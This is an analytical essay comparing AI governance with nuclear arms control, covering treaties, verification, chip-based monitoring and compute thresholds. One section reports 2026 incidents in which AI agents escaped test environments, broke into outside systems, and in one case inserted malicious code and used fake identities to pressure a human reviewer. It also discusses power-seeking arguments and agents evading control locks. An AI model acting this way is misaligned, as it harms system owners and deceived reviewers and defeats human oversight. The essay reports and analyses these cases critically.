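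The case for ambitious proposals depends least on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan alone shows that a great power can offer, on conditions, to give up its most powerful weapon. This precedent does not make such proposals likely to succeed, but an analogy can still show that an idea is worth investigating.

Hatz's defence therefore answers anyone who wants to drop the comparison altogether. Most critics object only to copying nuclear institutions, and she largely agrees with them. She looked for works that drew lessons from nuclear history, and scholars who thought there were none had little reason to write one. Her 43 studies are therefore good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence of how often it helps them.

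### What the two have in common

AI shares the features that led Zaidi and Dafoe to choose the nuclear case. People saw at once that nuclear technology was powerful, argued about what it would do, and in many cases feared for human survival. States competed for it, and the science behind it was complex and moved fast.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities and ten differences, and consider the differences more important. They call it fortunate that both technologies need physical inputs that few countries control, enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. In Keynes's scheme, several of their other similarities belong with the unsettled properties. They write that both technologies can cause mutual assured destruction and that both "led to arms races", though most of the scholars Hatz reviewed deny the second claim about AI as a whole.

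### What differs

Zaidi and Dafoe's own list of differences covers both the technologies and the times.

| Subject | Nuclear technology, 1943–51 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, though the basic science was known | More public and international |
| Economic use | Unclear, and at few sites | Already large and widespread, with lower barriers to entry |
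| Seeing the danger | Fairly easy | Harder, since accident risks can seem subtle or fantastic |
| Preventing accidents | Easier | Harder, since the systems adapt |
| Checking on rivals | Easier, since tests and missiles are visible | Harder |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack | No obvious ceiling |
| Political moment | The end of a catastrophic war | No such shock |
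| Example of harm | Two destroyed cities | Perhaps none before governments have to act |
| Relations between great powers | Recent allies with incompatible economic systems | Interests less directly opposed |
| Knowledge of each other | Little | More |

Most of these differences make AI harder to govern, but the last two make it easier. The United States knows far more about China today than it knew about Stalin's Soviet Union, and the American and Chinese economies depend on each other. But the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, so Zaidi and Dafoe's March 2021 account of great-power relations now looks somewhat optimistic.

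### A technology for everything

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of fission in world politics is as a weapon, whereas AI has uses in almost every trade. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this difference makes the nuclear comparison a poor basis for policy. It says that AI "is not itself a weapon", and that work on an IAEA for AI takes time away from the bodies that already regulate medicines, aircraft and telecommunications.

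Some of this difference comes from hindsight. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Röhrlich points out that the future of nuclear energy was as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI is to policymakers now. But no economy depended on atomic energy in 1946, so governments could have restricted it then with little disruption. A general restriction on AI would affect more than a billion users, many of whom would object.

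This difference makes AI as a whole much harder to govern, but it makes many ordinary uses easier to govern, because a regulator that already approves medical devices can examine one that contains AI. AI Frontiers' approach is weakest for the most capable models. A body that regulates one use cannot control a model that could do serious harm in many different uses, or during testing, before it is put to use. In June 2025, AI Frontiers described it as uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. Since then, Mythos has found serious weaknesses in widely used software, which is a dangerous ability in a general-purpose tool. A nuclear-style regime could make sense for a few frontier models, even though it makes no sense for a program that drafts emails.

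### Companies in the lead

According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. The Manhattan Project also used companies, but as contractors. The chemical firm DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium works for a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the result.

Private leadership in AI should make the technology easier to govern within a single country, though people usually count it as an obstacle. A company has to obey the law, and a government can act against it without starting a war. A government that makes a dangerous technology itself has to be its own regulator. The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it regulated safety badly.

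Governments may not use this advantage. In June 2026 Ferguson described two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

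The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company then agreed to take three steps by 31 December: form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and would "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

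These pledges are more specific than anything in the original accord, and the administration got them from six rival companies in about two months. But they remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers have not signed. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas a state under inspection does not employ the IAEA's inspectors. Companies choose their own financial auditors too, and that works tolerably well, but American law requires those audits and a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no comparable legal requirement or public oversight.

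Private leadership therefore makes AI easier to govern at home, if a government is willing to pass laws. But it complicates governance between countries, because treaties bind states rather than the companies developing AI. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which holds each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to monitor their companies.

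### No AI Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero call nuclear governance a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and many people assume that governments will not act until it does. The think tank Chatham House argued in March 2026 that only a major crisis would bring about worldwide coordination. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) puts the chance of some AI disaster at over 90 percent, a personal guess for which he gives no basis. He fears that even a disaster would not unite people enough, because companies would still compete for profit and the United States and China for power.

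The nuclear record supports him. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders they had to stop the bomb from spreading. The IAEA was founded more than a decade later, and CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* points out that a stable peace can take decades to establish. Hiroshima made governments discuss control, but it also convinced Stalin that he had to speed up his own bomb program.

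The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did what its makers intended, but an AI disaster would more likely be a failure of the technology, so its effect might be different. A closer nuclear parallel would be the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986, which frightened the state that owned the reactor as well as its neighbours. Five months later governments adopted two treaties, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Both were modest, but states agreed on them far faster than on anything that followed Hiroshima.

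AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which makes it somewhat harder to govern because voters and officials have to act on arguments and small incidents. This difference matters less than critics of the comparison suppose, because Hiroshima did not produce the control of nuclear weapons they credit it with. Whether an AI disaster led to control would also depend on the kind of disaster. If an attacker used AI to cripple an enemy's power grid, other states might conclude that they needed the same weapon, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

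### How much is enough?

A state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons. If it wants 100 warheads to survive and expects one in five to do so, it needs 500, and the next 500 add almost nothing to deterrence. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such levelling off in the value of AI. A better model might always help its owner, so two rivals would have no natural stopping point.

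The superpowers kept building warheads after they had enough to retaliate, partly because the number they needed could change. If the enemy's missiles become accurate enough to destroy nine warheads in ten, a state that wants 100 to survive needs 1,000. Much of the build-up had little to do with such calculations, as Kennedy's Minuteman programme showed. Still, the idea of "enough" gave negotiators an argument for limits once each side was confident it could retaliate. Negotiators on AI would lack that argument, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

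AI Frontiers points out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises more gradually with performance. This difference makes AI easier to govern. In a world without nuclear weapons, a few hidden bombs could be decisive, so disarmament needs almost perfect inspection. If a slightly better AI gives only a slight advantage, a state gains little from minor cheating, and the others can tolerate imperfect inspection.

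That comfort depends on AI capabilities not jumping suddenly. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give its first owner a lasting lead, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Garton Ash reports that many people in Silicon Valley expect something close to superintelligence within a couple of years, once AI systems can train their own successors. If they are right, a small violation just before the jump could matter more than any hidden bomb. Whether such a jump will happen is perhaps the most important unsettled question about AI, and nuclear history doesn't help answer it.

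### Released to the public

No government has ever put a nuclear weapon on sale, but ChatGPT had a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months. A developer cannot take back a model it has released openly, and Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous material. A company that offers a model only as an online service keeps more control, because it can refuse a customer or withdraw the model.

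This makes AI much harder to govern than the bomb for states trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but it makes public oversight easier. American voters had no chance to judge the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. Today anyone can try an AI model, researchers outside the companies can look for its faults, and politicians who want to regulate AI don't have to explain what it is.

The public sees only the models that companies release, and learns about stronger internal ones mainly from leaks and official statements. If companies keep more of their best models to themselves, those models will spread less easily, but citizens will also be less able to judge them. The secrecy of the Manhattan Project involved the same tradeoff.

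### Where to draw the line

Klyman and Piliero emphasize that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use". A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, two processes that they say have no peaceful purpose. The United States therefore has agreements with nearly fifty countries to trade in civilian nuclear technology while preventing its use in weapons. AI has no equivalent line. A system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and one that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation.

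Critics like Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the line is between peaceful and military nuclear technology. France has extracted plutonium from spent fuel for decades and uses it in its power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 even promised its members the benefits of "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", such as digging canals. The test ban treaty of 1996, which has never come into force, forbids nuclear explosions for any purpose. Governments moved the line although the physics had not changed, which supports Röhrlich's point that such lines are negotiated.

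She is right about the history, but the difficulty remains. Nuclear negotiators could set limits that inspectors could measure, such as the 3.67 percent cap on uranium enrichment in the 2015 deal with Iran. AI negotiators can agree on a line too, but they would have few ways to measure which side of it a model is on, since the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on who is using it. This makes AI harder to govern, but the contrast with a supposedly clear nuclear line makes the task look more hopeless than it is.

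Klyman and Piliero propose regulating conduct. One of their examples is the Soviet-American agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea, which let both navies keep their ships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required warning of some of them. Governments could similarly warn one another of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of a very large training run. A less encouraging example is the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Within three years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Hacking is easier to deny than a dangerous manoeuvre that the other ship's crew can see.

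### A bomb has no aims

The differences so far all concern what people do with the technology. A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, but it does not pursue goals. AI developers now build agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running programs and using websites with little supervision. These agents can act in ways their makers did not intend and would have forbidden.

Garton Ash describes several cases from 2026. Agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped closed test environments and broke into outside systems. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos online, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a human reviewer to approve it. Garton Ash compares these systems to the agents of a ruthless foreign power. Some of his evidence is weak. For one detail of the OpenAI case, he relies partly on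 confirmation from ChatGPT, and a chatbot's answer is not a record of what other AI systems did.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined several break-ins by its own models. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, because the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases, which did not include the British one. It had an interest in a mild verdict on its own product. Even so, its account fits the outline of these events better than the comparison with foreign spies does, because the models seem to have been pursuing goals that people gave them.

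That may not be much comfort. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, argues that harmless goals can lead to dangerous behaviour:

1. People give an AI system a goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system can achieve it more surely if it has more power, such as money, computers or access to other systems.
3. A capable enough system will work this out and seek power as a step towards its goal.

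The second step is sound for most goals. The third is less certain, because it assumes that the system pursues its goal single-mindedly and that training cannot make it respect limits. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with Hinton's argument but do not prove it, because breaking into one company's system to finish a test is very different from seeking power in general. The incidents do show that limits can fail in practice, even when the developer wants them to work.

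By Hesse's test, this difference is irrelevant to the lesson that rivals resist a deal that would keep them behind, but essential to any conclusion that depends on the owner's control of the technology. The American crew that bombed Hiroshima followed orders, and the bomb worked as its operators intended. Every kind of moral oversight assumes that if the right people decide to stop, the technology will stop. With an AI agent, the people in charge could rightly decide to stop it and still fail.

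Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear bombs. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for "the permissive action link for AI", a safety device that a country would want its rivals to have too. A lock on an AI agent would have to work even if the agent, unlike a bomb, tried to get around it because doing so was useful, and the agent might be better at finding a way than the people who designed the lock.

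Such a device would also be hard to share. Hatz reports a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. The more complex the safety technology, the more closely the two sides had to work together, and the more each risked revealing about its own weapons. American officials could share the idea of a coded lock by describing it publicly. But a method for controlling an AI agent may be hard to separate from the methods that make it capable, so a company or government would hesitate to hand it over.

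AI is technically harder to govern than nuclear weapons because AI systems can act on their own, but it could be politically easier. A state that builds a bomb becomes more dangerous to its enemies and has to worry mainly about accidents and retaliation. A state that builds an AI it cannot control is also in danger from the AI, so it has a selfish reason to hold back even if its rival does not.

This reason for restraint works only on people who believe in the danger. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe described the accident risks of AI as subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic-seeming. Those risks seem less fantastic after this year's break-ins. Garton Ash reports that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have signed an open letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. President Trump has dismissed the idea.

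## Could limits on AI be checked as nuclear treaties were?

Even governments that wanted to slow AI down would hesitate to agree to do so without verification, a way to check that the others were keeping their word. Bitter rivals have been able to check each other's compliance with nuclear treaties. Their inspectors watched physical things, such as metal, missiles and tremors in the ground, and checking a limit on AI would require something comparable to watch.

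### What nuclear inspectors observe

The main methods and their records, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes them, are these:

| What the treaties limit | What verifiers observe | Known record |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of nuclear weapons | Accounts of uranium and plutonium, which inspectors compare with the material itself | No known attempt to divert a bomb's worth from an inspected plant, but several states built secret plants |
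| American and Russian missiles | Satellite images, exchanged data and visits to declared bases | One allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with the most inspections, against Russia |
| Nuclear tests | Seismic waves, sound waves and airborne particles, at about 300 stations | The stations detected all six North Korean tests |

The IAEA tries to detect when a state removes a "significant quantity" of material, its estimate of what one bomb requires. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors don't need to test every container to find a theft. If someone has taken material from ten containers out of a hundred, testing twenty at random gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection with the most sensitive material. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities,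 according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Baker puts its verification budget for 2022 at about 150 million dollars, which is very little for such an important service.

This works because every bomb needs fissile material, which is rare and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect.

The early inspectors mostly checked the sites that states declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, and the inspectors discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would detect and report any secret plant. After 1991 many states gave the IAEA wider powers under the Additional Protocol, including the right to swab surfaces for stray particles at almost any location. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but very few states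 are known to have tried to cheat under it, and the IAEA still relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

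Seismology alone could not determine the right number of inspections. Suppose there are 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, six of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would give a 24 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give 48 percent. Whether either chance is high enough depends on how much harm six secret tests would do and how much a government would lose by being caught. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and some senators thought seven visits were far too few.

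Science helped narrow the dispute. Washington had earlier asked for about twenty visits a year, and it lowered that number partly because new research found fewer earthquakes in the Soviet Union that could be mistaken for explosions than American officials had assumed. But science could also prolong the argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, concludes that evidence limits the plausible answers but governments decide how much risk to accept.

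In another article, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. That choice is sometimes reasonable. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for satellite inspections, because American officials trusted US intelligence to detect a Soviet violation. But the ban on biological weapons also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

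### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Khrushchev had a reason to keep the number of visits low, since inspectors might also spy. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of access does both, no treaty will suit both sides, even if both would gain from having fewer weapons. Stalin had this problem in 1946, when inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have learned where to bomb his atomic plants.

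Careful design can make limits easier to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Under New START, the country being inspected put soft covers over its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

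The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have used two variables to examine why some technologies are harder to limit than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much access inspectors need. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors might learn.

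| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, at first with satellites as the only check | Warships: limits in 1922 and 1930, with national intelligence as the check |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: hardly any limits |

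Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses overall, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no risk beyond the nuclear industry.

Vaynman and Volpe group AI with cyber weapons and expect that attempts to limit it will fail. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the software that plans a shop's deliveries may look much like the software that plans an army's. An inspector who examined the software closely could learn about both uses.

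Their verdict is too pessimistic for the largest training runs. Daley places the data centres that train frontier models somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and tell apart, and biotechnology, which is neither. A technology's place in the table can also change. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in silos, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. AI developers could likewise do their largest training runs in separate buildings, so that inspectors would see less of their other work.

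### Are chips like fissile material?

A treaty on AI could copy the nuclear approach by watching the scarce input, which for AI would be advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why this might work. Large collections of chips are easy to detect, their owners can keep others from using them, inspectors can count them, and very few companies make them. The first four rows of this table follow their list:

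| Question | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes, by its radiation and stray particles | Large data centres, yes; small or underground ones, perhaps not |
| Can an owner keep others from using it? | Yes | Yes |
| Can inspectors measure it? | By weight and isotope | By number and speed |
| How many suppliers are there? | A few states can enrich uranium or extract plutonium | One company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines that only one other company makes |
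| Does each new copy of the finished product need more of it? | Yes | No, because copying a model's weights needs no new chips, though running each copy uses some |
| Does a given amount keep its significance? | Largely | No, because chips and algorithms improve |

AI Frontiers rejects the comparison. It points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China, and expects Chinese companies to learn in time to make comparable ones. The smuggling evaded American export controls, but it matters less for a treaty between the United States and China, because the Chinese government would itself have to declare its chips and inspectors could look for any it left out. The concentration of chip suppliers is probably temporary, but uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than the planners of 1946 believed, and nuclear controls survived because inspectors could watch the plants that process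 it. Inspectors could also watch chip factories, which cost billions of dollars.

Inspectors could have managed the number of sites in 2023. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were then in the largest class, with a power supply above 100 megawatts. That is about a tenth of the number of facilities the IAEA visits, though companies have built many more large data centres since.

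Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than ones that states managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets. Governments would also have to start with a limited system that is easy to extend. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

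Baker's optimism depends on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a record of their activity that nobody can alter unnoticed. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are still in research and development. These include meters on the chips, proof of what a developer has trained, and off-switches.

### How a fixed limit wears away

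In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a treaty could use the same threshold.

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, delivered about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 chips for 100 days or 2,900 chips for 1,000 days. Eight of these chips with their supporting equipment draw about 10 kilowatts. The faster run would need about 37 megawatts and would be hard to hide. The slower one would need less than 4 megawatts, about as much as 3,000 American homes, but it would take almost three years, and the model would probably be outdated by the time it was finished.

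Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, is a little more than twice as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, and the generation after it is faster still. Some developers also train with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed again. The last row of the next table assumes, for illustration, that better algorithms reach the same ability with a quarter of the operations.

| Chips and methods | Operations needed | Useful operations per chip per second | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
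|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29,000 |
| B200 | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 13,000 |
| B200 with 8-bit numbers | 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6,400 |
| The same, with better algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1,600 |

Better chips make a forbidden training run easier to hide, but better algorithms are a worse problem because they let a developer reach the same ability with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the limit. To keep covering that ability, governments would have to cut the limit by three quarters, and every cut would mean another negotiation and more data centres to inspect. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when people use it.

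Meanwhile, the leading companies pass any fixed limit on training computation through ordinary progress. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations. A year later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which outside estimates put well above that number.

Nuclear limits also become outdated. Some critics think the IAEA's "significant quantities", its estimates of how much nuclear material could be enough for a bomb, are two to eight times too high, and modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than the agency assumes in its inspection schedules. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation needed to produce a dangerous model.

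### When a better check makes agreement harder

Daley considers a modest agreement in which Washington and Beijing would declare their largest training runs in advance. It would not limit AI, but it would spare each side some surprises. He thinks that even this could get caught in a loop:

1. The host fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts the data it hands over.
2. The watcher is then less certain that the host is complying.
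3. Opponents of the agreement in the watcher's own capital use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard takes more access, and the host's fear of spying grows.

Better AI can make this worse. A program that finds a hidden training run in a data centre's records might also work out how often a company runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The host also has to worry about what future programs will find in records it has already handed over.

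Coe and Vaynman's range helps show when Daley's warning applies. A better tool gets more out of the same data, so it lowers the minimum access the watcher needs and may also lower the maximum the host can allow. The tool helps if the minimum falls further than the maximum. Nuclear history is somewhat encouraging, since satellites needed no access, and better seismology let Washington ask for fewer visits without making each visit more revealing. AI could be different, because the tool that detects cheating may be equally good at spying.

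Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the inspectors collected and kept. The neutron measurements came close to this for missiles. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can do the same for frontier AI against a determined state. He also accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent dominance would have no reason to warn its rival.

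### Measuring a chip's electric current

Recent experiments give some grounds for optimism. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia chip. Their program used five seconds of readings to classify the chip as training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. It was right 97 percent of the time, even with models it had not seen before. The chip's operator controls the software but not the sensor, so the operator cannot simply report false figures.

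In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried another approach on the same type of chip, using a monitor that learned to recognize permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bouts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 29,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 3,300 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or investigate only a sample. Kimpson also found that if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work, the monitor would miss later training without giving any sign of a fault.

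Gargiulo and Kulp's paper also supports Daley's warning, noting that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even what users had typed. One remedy might be a deliberately crude sensor, because Gargiulo and Kulp's program did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. Someone would need to test whether such sparse readings protect the secrets.

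These sensors can detect training, but not whether the resulting model will be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that no comparable method yet detects harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. A treaty based on chips would therefore limit how much computation developers use, but the safety of their models would have to be tested in other ways.

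Proposals for checking limits on AI combine several methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international control, seven of which include on-site inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, for later checks that both sides could trust. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. This is easy to check, but idle chips cost their owners a great deal, so governments would probably accept it only if they were already very frightened.

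Daley wants scientists and companies from both countries to test such methods together before their governments settle on demands. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this with methods for detecting nuclear tests, and its work became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban. That took two decades, which is far too slow for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.
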